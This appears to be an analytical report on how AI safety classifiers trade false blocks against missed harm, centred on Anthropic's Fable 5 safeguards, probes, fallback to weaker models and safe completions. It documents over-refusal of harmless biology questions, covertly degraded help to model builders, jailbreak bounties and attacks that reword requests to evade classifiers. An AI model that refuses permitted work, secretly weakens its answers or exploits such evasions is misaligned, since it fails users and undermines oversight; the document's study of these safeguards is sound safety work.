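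If wrongly blocking a request does 1 unit of harm and missing a harmful one does 10,000, the threshold for blocking is about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the request is harmful. The operator should therefore block some requests that have a 99.98% chance of being harmless. In the first row of the table, the average flagged request has about a 1 in 400 chance of being harmful, well above the threshold. Blocking all the flagged requests does 38,000 units of harm through the 38,000 false flags and prevents 950,000 units through the 95 true ones.

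A milder response lowers the threshold, which justifies intervening on more requests. If the operator hands flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, and this reduces *C<sub>block</sub>* to 0.2, the threshold falls to about 1 in 50,000. But a milder response may prevent less harm. If the weaker model's answers still let through half the harm, the gain from each correct flag halves and the threshold doubles to about 1 in 25,000.

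The operator also has to translate the threshold into a classifier score, which is not usually the probability of harm in live traffic. Developers often train classifiers on a much higher proportion of harmful examples than live traffic contains. Elkan gives a formula for correcting scores for this difference. Suppose half the training examples were harmful, and the score is an accurate probability for that mix. In traffic where 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, a score of 0.99 means only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. The 1 in 10,000 threshold corresponds to a score of about 0.91, and the 1 in 50,000 threshold to about 0.67. The correction assumes that harmful and harmless requests in live traffic each resemble those in training. Classifiers also often give scores that are too extreme, so checking the threshold against labelled traffic is safer.

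### The trade-off curve

A lower threshold catches more harmful requests and blocks more harmless ones. A ROC curve plots the catch rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. At one end of the curve the classifier flags nothing, and at the other it flags everything. Flagging at random gives a straight line between the two ends, and a useful classifier's curve bends above that line.

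Changing the threshold moves the operator along the curve, which reduces one kind of error and increases the other. A better classifier has a higher curve, so it can reduce both.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Google DeepMind accepted more false positives in order to miss fewer attacks. The team built small classifiers that read the internal activity of Google's Gemini model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They set the threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors. At first, false positives on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 1. This gave few false positives but many misses, so they raised the weight on misses to 5. For the classifier they eventually selected, misses on short attacks fell from 16.7% to 8.6%, while false positives rose from 0.21% to 0.7% on short,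 ordinary prompts and from 2.0% to 6.7% on harmless security questions that resembled attacks. The new weights may also have selected a different training run, so the threshold might not explain the whole change.

Cunningham and colleagues got a better curve by replacing a classifier that read only the user's request with one that also read the model's answer in context. Both systems had thresholds that refused 0.1% of the same public chats. On live traffic, the new system refused about half as many requests, 0.038% compared with 0.073%. Paid testers who tried to defeat it also found about half as many serious weaknesses per thousand attempts. Changing the threshold alone could not have reduced both errors. However, the security result is based on only 13 weaknesses in the old system and two in the new one.

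For the same reason, operators should compare classifiers at the same false-positive rate. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports that its classifier scores 88.8% on F1, a common summary of accuracy, and that one of the DeepSeek models scores 88.5%. But when each may flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris catches 78.6% of harmful ones and the DeepSeek model catches 46.6%. A 5% rate would still produce half a million false flags in the ten-million-request example, so this comparison might not settle the choice for a large chatbot. Its operator needs to compare classifiers at a rate it can tolerate.

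The curve also depends on which harmful requests are in the test. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), loosening a filter's threshold barely changed how many harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection got an answer, but substantially increased the number from XSTest's unsafe prompts. An operator that tuned its filter on AdvBench alone might underestimate how many more harmful requests would be answered with a looser threshold.

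### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic designed its cybersecurity classifiers, like its biology classifier, to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and the company made the cybersecurity margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

One reason for the margin is that, under the cost rule, a request can exceed the threshold even when it is very probably harmless. Anthropic gives a second reason, which the rule leaves out because it is applied to each request separately. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier's boundary will reach only the requests in the margin, most of which are harmless.

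After restoring access to Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity tasks it wanted the classifiers to block, in four classes:

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can restrict access to people it trusts |
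| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, though the margin will catch some |

The high-risk class shows that classifiers can improve only so much. Breaking into a network may be a crime or a paid security test, depending on who does it and who gave permission. If a criminal and a hired tester type the same words, no classifier can distinguish them by the words alone. The operator can either choose which error to make or find out more about the user.

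The line between high-risk and low-risk flaw-finding depends on what other models can do. This is sensible, because *C<sub>miss</sub>* should include only harm that the attacker couldn't have done without the model. One of Anthropic's own changes is hard to justify by that standard alone. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws, so the bypass gave attackers little new. Anthropic still trained a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. The Amazon report had also led to the government order that took Fable 5 away from all its users, and some extra false positives probably did little harm compared with losing the whole model.

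Anthropic has since relaxed these rules. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, it promises users of Claude Code, its programming tool, about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than with Fable 5. This is partly because the classifier became more precise and partly because Anthropic decided to let the model look for software flaws, though not write code to exploit them. Allowing those requests would reduce interventions even if the classifier were no more accurate than before, so the 60% figure doesn't show how much the trade-off curve improved.

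The August update to the biology safeguards leaves a similar doubt, because Anthropic gave no miss rate for the retrained classifier and said only that it still "generally" caught harmful and dual-use requests.

### Problems with the cost rule

The biggest weakness of the rule is that *C<sub>miss</sub>* is a guess. It is an average over all harmful requests, most of which would probably lead to no actual harm even if the model answered them, while a very few might contribute to a disaster. If that average were 1,000,000 units instead of 10,000, the threshold would fall to about 1 in a million. In the example, where 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, the operator would then have to block any request it knew nothing about. With a high enough estimate of *C<sub>miss</sub>*, the rule therefore supports withdrawing the model.

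Kramár and colleagues chose their weights by judgement. At a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, their final weights imply that one missed attack is as bad as about 10,000 false blocks on ordinary traffic, compared with 2,000 under their original weights. They changed the weights because they disliked the error rates that the original ones produced.

Working backwards like this is reasonable if the operator does it openly. Suppose a looser setting would raise the false-positive rate in the example from 0.05% to 0.38%, adding 33,000 false blocks. With *C<sub>miss</sub>* at 10,000, the looser setting would have to catch at least four more of the 100 harmful requests to be worthwhile. People who can't agree on how bad a missed request is may still be able to agree on whether catching four more is worth 33,000 more false blocks.

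The rule also treats the probability of harm as fixed, although attackers change their requests in response to the classifier. The Gemini classifier that missed 8.6% of short attacks missed 42% after another model reworded them. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 14 attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, attempts are not independent, and repeated flags would draw attention to the account. Lowering the threshold may catch some of the reworded requests, but it also blocks more legitimate users, who have no reason to disguise what they ask.

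Another objection is that adding up losses is unfair, because it treats 38,000 small losses as equivalent to a few large ones, and the people who bear the small losses never agreed to the exchange. The potential victims of a cyberattack didn't agree to bear the risk either, so the objection doesn't show that the operator should block less. Blocks do more damage when they fall repeatedly on the same people, so the operator could use a higher *C<sub>block</sub>* for users it has already blocked several times, but those users will include attackers too.

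Finally, the formula doesn't account for human reviewers' time. When reviewers can't check every flag, a stricter threshold can help them find more harmful requests, even if it catches fewer overall. Suppose the operator's staff can examine only 1,000 flags, chosen at random. At a false-positive rate of 0.38%, with 95 harmful requests among the flags, they will find two or three. If a stricter threshold cuts the false-positive rate to 0.05% and catches only 60 harmful requests, they will find about 12.

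Reviewers may also stop taking the flags seriously. Axelsson knew of no experiments on security staff, but he cited studies of people who monitor industrial plants, which suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings were false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies that specify a waiting time before responding to an alarm, because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. An automatic switch to a weaker model takes no reviewer time, so an operator can justify it on much weaker evidence than calling in a person would require.

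## Classifiers that block requests and answers

How many harmless requests a classifier blocks depends on its threshold and on what it has learned to treat as harmful. The best-documented method of teaching it this is Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic published in 2025. The company published a successor that needs much less compute in January 2026 and extended this work to Claude Fable 5 in June. It then spent the rest of the year narrowing what Fable 5's classifiers blocked.

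### From written rules to a filter

The developer first writes a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifier should allow and forbid. In the example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, the rules allow recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas. A language model then writes many requests and answers of each kind. To add variety, the developer has some of these translated and others rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

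The developer trains smaller language models on these examples to tell forbidden content from allowed content. Anthropic also trained its classifiers on a fixed set of harmless questions from a contractor to reduce over-refusal. In the 2025 system, one classifier checks the user's request and can block it, and another does the same for the answer.

This method lets a developer change what the filter blocks without retraining the main model. To exempt a legitimate use, the developer edits the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifier. However, the classifier learns from invented requests, and real users may phrase theirs differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who built the 2026 successor, suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve classifiers.

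### The first version

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack its prototype classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype was impractical to use because it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing.

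An updated version kept most of the protection with much smaller drawbacks. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, of which 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The rise in refusals was not statistically significant, so the true increase could have been close to zero or noticeably larger.

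A 4.4% success rate on a fixed set of attempts is weak evidence of how a system will hold up against someone who keeps trying. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public, with eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days. By the end of the seventh day, four participants had got answers to all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

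The demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly set them off and retrain the classifiers against a new technique.

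### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues first changed the classifier's input. The old system checked requests and answers separately, so it could miss an answer that looks harmless by itself but can be dangerous as a reply to a particular question. Their exchange classifier checks the answer in the context of the request, while the model is still writing. This change roughly halved both refusals and serious weaknesses, but the safeguard needed 50% more compute because a larger model now had to process every answer.

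To reduce the compute needed, Anthropic put a lighter classifier in front of the exchange classifier. The lighter one checks every exchange and uses about a third as much compute. When it flags an exchange, the system passes the exchange to the exchange classifier instead of refusing. A mistaken flag at this stage uses a little extra compute and the user never notices, so the operator can set the lighter classifier to flag anything slightly suspicious. It passed on about 10% of traffic. If the exchange classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the pair uses an average of 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units. Newer models and better engineering saved more, and the whole system used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's safeguards also have two stages, but the first detects sensitive topics, while Anthropic's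 detects jailbreak attempts.

The last change was to replace the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple formula that reads the main model's own activations. The model has to compute these numbers anyway to write its answer. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the probe calculates

*P*(harmful) = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights that the probe learns in training, *b* is a learned constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. For a version of Google's Gemma model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many.

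A probe that scores every token could easily block an answer because of one odd word, so the system averages the scores over neighbouring tokens. Training is also difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may open in exactly the same way as a harmless one. With ordinary training, the probe would learn to score that shared opening as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, which lets it score a harmless opening as harmless.

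In the final system, the probe scores all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then decides on those exchanges using a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. On a collection of earlier attacks, the two together caught more than either did alone, apparently because they tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computing cost of the safeguard (old design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
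|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, separate classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A serious weakness here is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

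The table lists a refusal rate of 0.073% for the old design, although the 2025 figure was 0.38%. For the table, Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the old design, set its threshold so that it refused 0.1% of a public collection of chats, and then measured refusals in its first week on live traffic. The 2025 figure was the increase in refusals in one small sample, with a different threshold. Anthropic's announcement of the successor compares the new design's rate of 0.05% with 0.38% and reports an 87% drop. Compared with 0.073%, the drop is about 32%, which is the better estimate of what the new design achieved.

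The last step made the system much cheaper to run, but the final system refuses about 40% more traffic than the two-stage system without a probe. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The second stage may correct many of those mistakes, but any that remain affect scientists, who already get a disproportionate number of refusals.

The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the old design's rate, they would have expected to find three or four, but there was still about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. However, a successful jailbreak may not give the attacker everything they want. Two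 techniques that Anthropic studied cut the model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%.

### Fable 5's broad launch

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to weapons. When it launched the model on 9 June 2026, Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough, because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research and models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, the underlying model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and it beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. Gene therapists use this virus to deliver treatments, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic also judged that the model fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this judgement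 was much less clear than for earlier models.

The company therefore had Fable 5 pass most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, along with requests involving offensive cybersecurity and attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competitor. It told users at launch that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would catch harmless requests, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on the cybersecurity classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

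A small independent test in June gave some idea of how broad the biology block was. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, published on a personal web page, tested Fable 5 through Claude Code on 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. The classifiers blocked 43 of the 120. Opus 4.8 answered all of them in the same set-up.

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
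|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about what happens to a giraffe population when conditions favour the tallest and another about which human senses detect chemicals. Answering either seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

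The overall figure of 36% means little because it depends on the choice of subjects. The classifiers blocked 43 of 60 questions in four subjects and none in the others, so a test with more philosophy questions would have produced a lower figure. The samples are also small, so even where the classifiers blocked all 15 questions, the true rate for similar questions could be as low as about 78%. The page emphasizes that the classifiers blocked more questions in school biology than in virology, but a gap that large between two groups of 15 would arise by chance about one time in ten. The test used the first 15 questions in each subject, not a random sample, and covered one configuration at one time, as the page warns. Still, the central finding is believable, since Anthropic had said it was blocking nearly all biology.

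The test also found that a block can stop a whole job when one program is running several agents, because in this set-up a block appeared as an error message, with no answer from the weaker model. A count of blocks doesn't measure this disruption.

The cybersecurity classifiers probably targeted practical work, such as writing code that exploits a flaw, rather than textbook questions, so the result for computer security may not show that they were precise. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports complaints from researchers that simple practical tasks such as analysing code set off the filters.

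A user can also trigger a classifier without typing anything suspicious. One disease modeller typed only a greeting to Fable 5 and was switched to the weaker model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a similar system in Claude Opus 5, released later that summer, in which a probe passes anything it flags to a second model. According to Anthropic, the checks on Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including search results, files and its memory of past conversations. If Fable 5's checks worked the same way, something other than the greeting might have triggered the switch.

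### Narrowing from August to November

In August, after consulting internal and external experts, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

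Two more updates followed with the releases of Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. The November figures come from *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), which also reports an overall fall of about 55%.

| Update | Subject | Reported fall in interventions | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Biology | about 85% | Fable 5 at launch |
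| September | Cybersecurity | about 60% per Claude Code session | Fable 5's previous safeguards |
| November | Cybersecurity | about 60% | Fable 5.1 |
| November | Biology | about 40% | Fable 5.1 |

Combined, these reductions would leave biology interventions about 91% below their level at launch, and cybersecurity interventions about 84% below their level before September. But the figures don't quite measure the same things. Anthropic described the 85% in August as a fall in all biology fallbacks (requests handed to a weaker model), and in September as a fall in mistaken flags on elementary biology and medical questions. The difference could be large. If 80 of every 100 biology fallbacks had been elementary questions and 20 had been professional research, an 85% cut in the elementary ones alone would leave 12 + 20 = 32 fallbacks. That would be a 68% fall overall, with no reduction for the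 researchers.

The September figure is also ambiguous. In its announcement of Fable 5.1, Anthropic says in one place that the new safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, and in another that users will see about 60% fewer interventions per session. These measures differ because some interventions stopped when Anthropic began letting the model look for software flaws, and those were not false positives under the old policy. The model still hands off requests to search for flaws in compiled programs.

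A company can widen a classifier's safety margin and still block less if it permits more kinds of work and the classifier draws the boundary more accurately. In its system card for Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic says it chose a wider margin because the model had become better at cyberattacks. It also reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

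Changes in who uses the model could also lower the number of blocks. A biologist who gave up on Fable 5 in June no longer adds to the count. Others may have moved to Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards. Organisations can apply for it through verification programmes that Anthropic had recently expanded, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Either change would reduce blocks per session on Fable without making its classifiers more precise. Running the old and new classifiers on the same traffic would remove this doubt.

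### Launching broad and narrowing later

The case for Anthropic's approach depends on what users would have had otherwise. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 without strong safeguards, so the practical alternative to getting the weaker model 5% of the time was getting it all the time. Anyone who disliked the blocks could keep using Opus 4.8 on the same terms. On this view, biologists lost nothing from the broad block, and programmers got a better model about two months before the narrower biology classifier was ready.

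This is a strong argument if the narrower classifier didn't exist in June. The August version shows that a less disruptive filter was possible, but a necessity test should compare only the options available at the time. Anthropic could have launched with its old, narrow biology classifier, which it considered inadequate, or delayed the release for everyone. Given those alternatives, the broad block looks like the least disruptive adequate response.

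Blocking school biology is harder to defend. Anthropic's earlier classifiers could already tell college chemistry homework from making chemical weapons, so they should have been able to recognize a question about giraffes as harmless. The company might reply that it had widened the block from weapons to a much larger area of research, and that its old training data was little help in separating harmless biology from this new area. That would explain a few weeks of crude blocking, but it also means the original block became less proportionate with each week that a better classifier could have replaced it.

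The main objection is that users who met the blocks were paying a premium while supplying the data that Anthropic needed to fix them. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5. Anthropic also required 30 days' retention of all traffic on the model, partly to find and reduce false positives. Mowshowitz's comparison answers this objection for customers who knew what they were buying, because they could have stayed with Opus. The comparison doesn't help a student who subscribed for help with biology coursework and discovered the block afterwards. Anthropic announced the block at launch, but a student who saw only the 5% average would not have expected it.

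A more serious problem is that Anthropic published precise figures for the blocks it removed but almost none for the harmful requests it might now miss. It gave no miss rate in August, and in November it said only that Fable 5.2's safeguards were as robust as the previous version's. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports the only specific catch rate, more than 99%, but it covers only the technique that led to the June suspension. Anthropic also commissioned outside attacks on Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. That is useful evidence that protection hasn't collapsed, but it can't show whether the safeguards miss slightly more than before.

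Anthropic has published such rates for another safeguard on the same model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that prompts Fable 5 to assess each conversation just after it has responded. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These rates measure agreement with another classifier, which makes mistakes of its own. A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking, since it is 20 times the share of traffic that the 2026 system refuses. It is tolerable here because a flag can lead to a review without interrupting the user. Since June the monitor has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so the lack of known failures in the blocking classifiers is weak evidence that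 they miss little.

In its account of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic explains that it also relies on access controls, safety training and monitoring after the fact. It could reasonably accept a few more misses by the classifier if those other layers would catch them. But outsiders can't judge that trade-off without knowing how many more the classifier misses.

Users notice and complain when a classifier blocks a harmless question, but usually only the attacker knows when it lets a harmful one through. A company that responds to complaints will therefore tend to loosen its classifiers, whether or not they have become more accurate. This makes it more important to report misses as well as blocks. Publishing an overall miss rate might give attackers some information, but little that would help them get through, and Anthropic published the rate of serious weaknesses for its 2026 system. For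 each update, the company could run the old and new classifiers on the same private set of harmful requests and publish the change in misses alongside the fall in blocks.

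## What happens after a request is flagged

The damage from a wrong flag depends on what the operator does next. A disease researcher whose question is wrongly flagged by a classifier may get a refusal, a general answer without the details, or a full answer from a weaker model. The operator can also weaken the answer without telling the researcher, or suspend the account. Each of these actions gives a different value of *C<sub>block</sub>* in the cost rule for blocking, and most also change how much harm a correct flag prevents.

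### Partial answers

OpenAI used to train its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that this worked badly for dual-use questions. In one example, o3, an earlier OpenAI model, received two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. It fully answered the neutral-sounding request and flatly refused the more suspicious-sounding one. Its training had taught it to react to the user's apparent intent, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the information is.

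For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a method called safe completion, which judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response. It answers harmless questions directly. If the policy restricts a subject without banning it, the model gives general guidance and leaves out the operational details. If it can't safely answer even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives. In a second stage of training, the model writes its own answers, and each earns a reward

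*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is how helpful the answer is and *s* is how well it complies with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented scores, that a full answer to a dual-use question has *h* = 1 and *s* = 0.2, a flat refusal has *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, and a general answer has *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1. The rewards are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the general answer.

The formula doesn't strictly enforce the policy, though. An answer with a mild violation (*s* = 0.8) and full details (*h* = 1) would score 0.8, higher than the perfectly safe one. This may be why safe completion made one test model slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

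That test compared two versions of a small reasoning model that differed only in their safety training. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They judged the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, the two models scored equally well on safety in automated grading, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale.

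GPT-5's mistakes were also milder than o3's. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers to the biology prompts, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the two models differ in many other ways, so safe completion may explain only part of the gap.

Users with harmless questions gained less than these results suggest. In the controlled comparison, helpfulness rose by more than a point on malicious prompts but only slightly on benign and dual-use ones. A flat refusal scores 1 and a reply with safety advice scores 2, so a one-point gain can simply mean a more informative refusal. Some of that gain probably reached legitimate users, because the grader tended to label doubtful prompts malicious. But safe completion hasn't ended over-refusal, since GPT-5 refused two thirds of the hardest prompts in *Health-ORSC-Bench*.

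A partial answer also helps some people more than others. When asked the neutral version of the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 withheld the currents and battery types but offered a circuit template without numbers. A licensed professional could fill in the manufacturer's figures in perhaps half an hour, but a physics student would still be unable to finish an exercise.

More recent work tries to get similar behaviour without retraining the model. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's decision to refuse and steers its internal activity so that the refusal comes with an explanation and constructive alternatives.

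People seem to prefer partial answers to refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 Americans to imagine a benign or malicious reason for a question and then rate the reply, which gave 3,840 ratings. The reply was a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, a refusal with an offer of related information, partial compliance or full compliance. Participants liked full compliance best. Compared with that, partial compliance lowered ratings less than half as much as a bare refusal did, and the other two kinds of refusal fell in between. The imagined motive made almost no difference. Yet the nine language models tested rarely gave partial answers, and the models that developers use to score answers during training often ranked partial answers last.

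The study's limits include role-playing and single questions with prewritten replies. A more serious limit is that its partial answers were deliberately vague, with no mention that anything was missing, whereas GPT-5 had openly listed what it would not provide. Some participants may have liked the vague answers because they didn't notice the omission, and a user who relies on such an answer could be worse off than one who is refused and looks elsewhere. The ratings also measure how people felt about a reply, and nobody had to use it to finish a task.

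### Fallback to a weaker model

Fallback gives the user a complete answer from a less capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the result of a flag depends on how the user reaches the model. The company's own apps automatically switch to the latest Opus model and notify the user. Software that calls the model directly gets an error with a reason, unless its developer has turned fallback on. A classifier's mistake can therefore leave some customers with no answer, while others get a slightly worse one.

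Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and scored the flagged questions in two ways. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered those questions and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure, which moved it from second place to 94th. Opus must have correctly answered flagged questions making up about 37.6% of the test. If it got 90% of the flagged questions right, the classifiers flagged about 42% of the test.

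These scores also put an upper limit on how much performance was lost even with fallback. Without classifiers, Fable 5 could have scored at most 100%, which is 44.4 points more than it scored with refusals. Fallback recovered 37.6 of those points, or at least about 85% of the loss. This good result comes from a test on which the weaker model was nearly as good as the stronger one. On Vals AI's overall index, which contains few flagged subjects, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

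Fable 5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's general index with a score of 64.9, even though about 8% of tasks fell back. It also set a record of 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, despite refusing 9% of the questions.

The clearest evidence comes from comparing Fable with Mythos, which is the same model with looser safeguards. In Anthropic's own tests in September, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on a coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The extra safeguards therefore lowered the score by about five points, even though Opus 4.8 finished the cybersecurity tasks that Fable could not. In November the gap on a benchmark of scientific research tasks was much smaller, 75.3% against 74.6%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and could easily be due to chance.

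Falling back to a weaker model harms long tasks more than single questions. Suppose a task has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish the task 67% of the time, while a weaker model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish it 36% of the time. If a flag at step 11 moves the rest of the task to the weaker model, the chance of success is 49%, so a single flag removes more than half of the stronger model's advantage. The weaker model also has to continue a plan it might not have chosen.

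Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, gives some support for this. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work. Opus 4.8 working by itself passed 15.8%. The tasks that triggered the classifiers differed from the rest, and many were scientific, so the gap between the first two figures reflects task difficulty as well as the switch to Opus 4.8. The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. Refusals on about 35% of tasks would give an overall pass rate of about 21.0%, but the evaluators reported 22.0%, perhaps because they counted refusals and switches in different ways.

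During these tests, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. A person who left an agent running overnight might never check them.

Falling back to a weaker model fits Anthropic's aim in preventing misuse rather well. The company wanted to withhold help that people couldn't get elsewhere, and anyone could already ask Opus 4.8, which has its own classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. A refusal would add protection only if those older safeguards were inadequate. By the same reasoning, the weaker model must not be capable enough to give dangerous help. If each new Opus is more capable than the last, an operator that always falls back to the newest one will eventually provide the help it meant to withhold.

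### Fable 5's hidden limits

The original system card for Fable 5 described its hidden safeguard as "interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness" at building frontier (the most advanced) language models (quoted in Ready, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Fable 5 would still answer requests for help building these models, but Anthropic would make it less effective by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or using a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the part of the passage that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces.

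Anthropic feared speeding up rivals whose models might be as dangerous as its own but have weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but the developers it worried about most were the most likely to ignore the ban.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called it "shockingly hostile". Ready runs a small travel app and had trained his own models to rank search results. He wrote that if Claude gave him bad advice about those models, he couldn't tell whether Claude was confused, the problem had no solution or a hidden policy had taken effect.

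Anthropic had backed down by the day after the launch. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez, as reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users when their…* (2026), that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers calling the model directly would get a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company said. It kept the restriction itself and gave a further reason for it: to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips.

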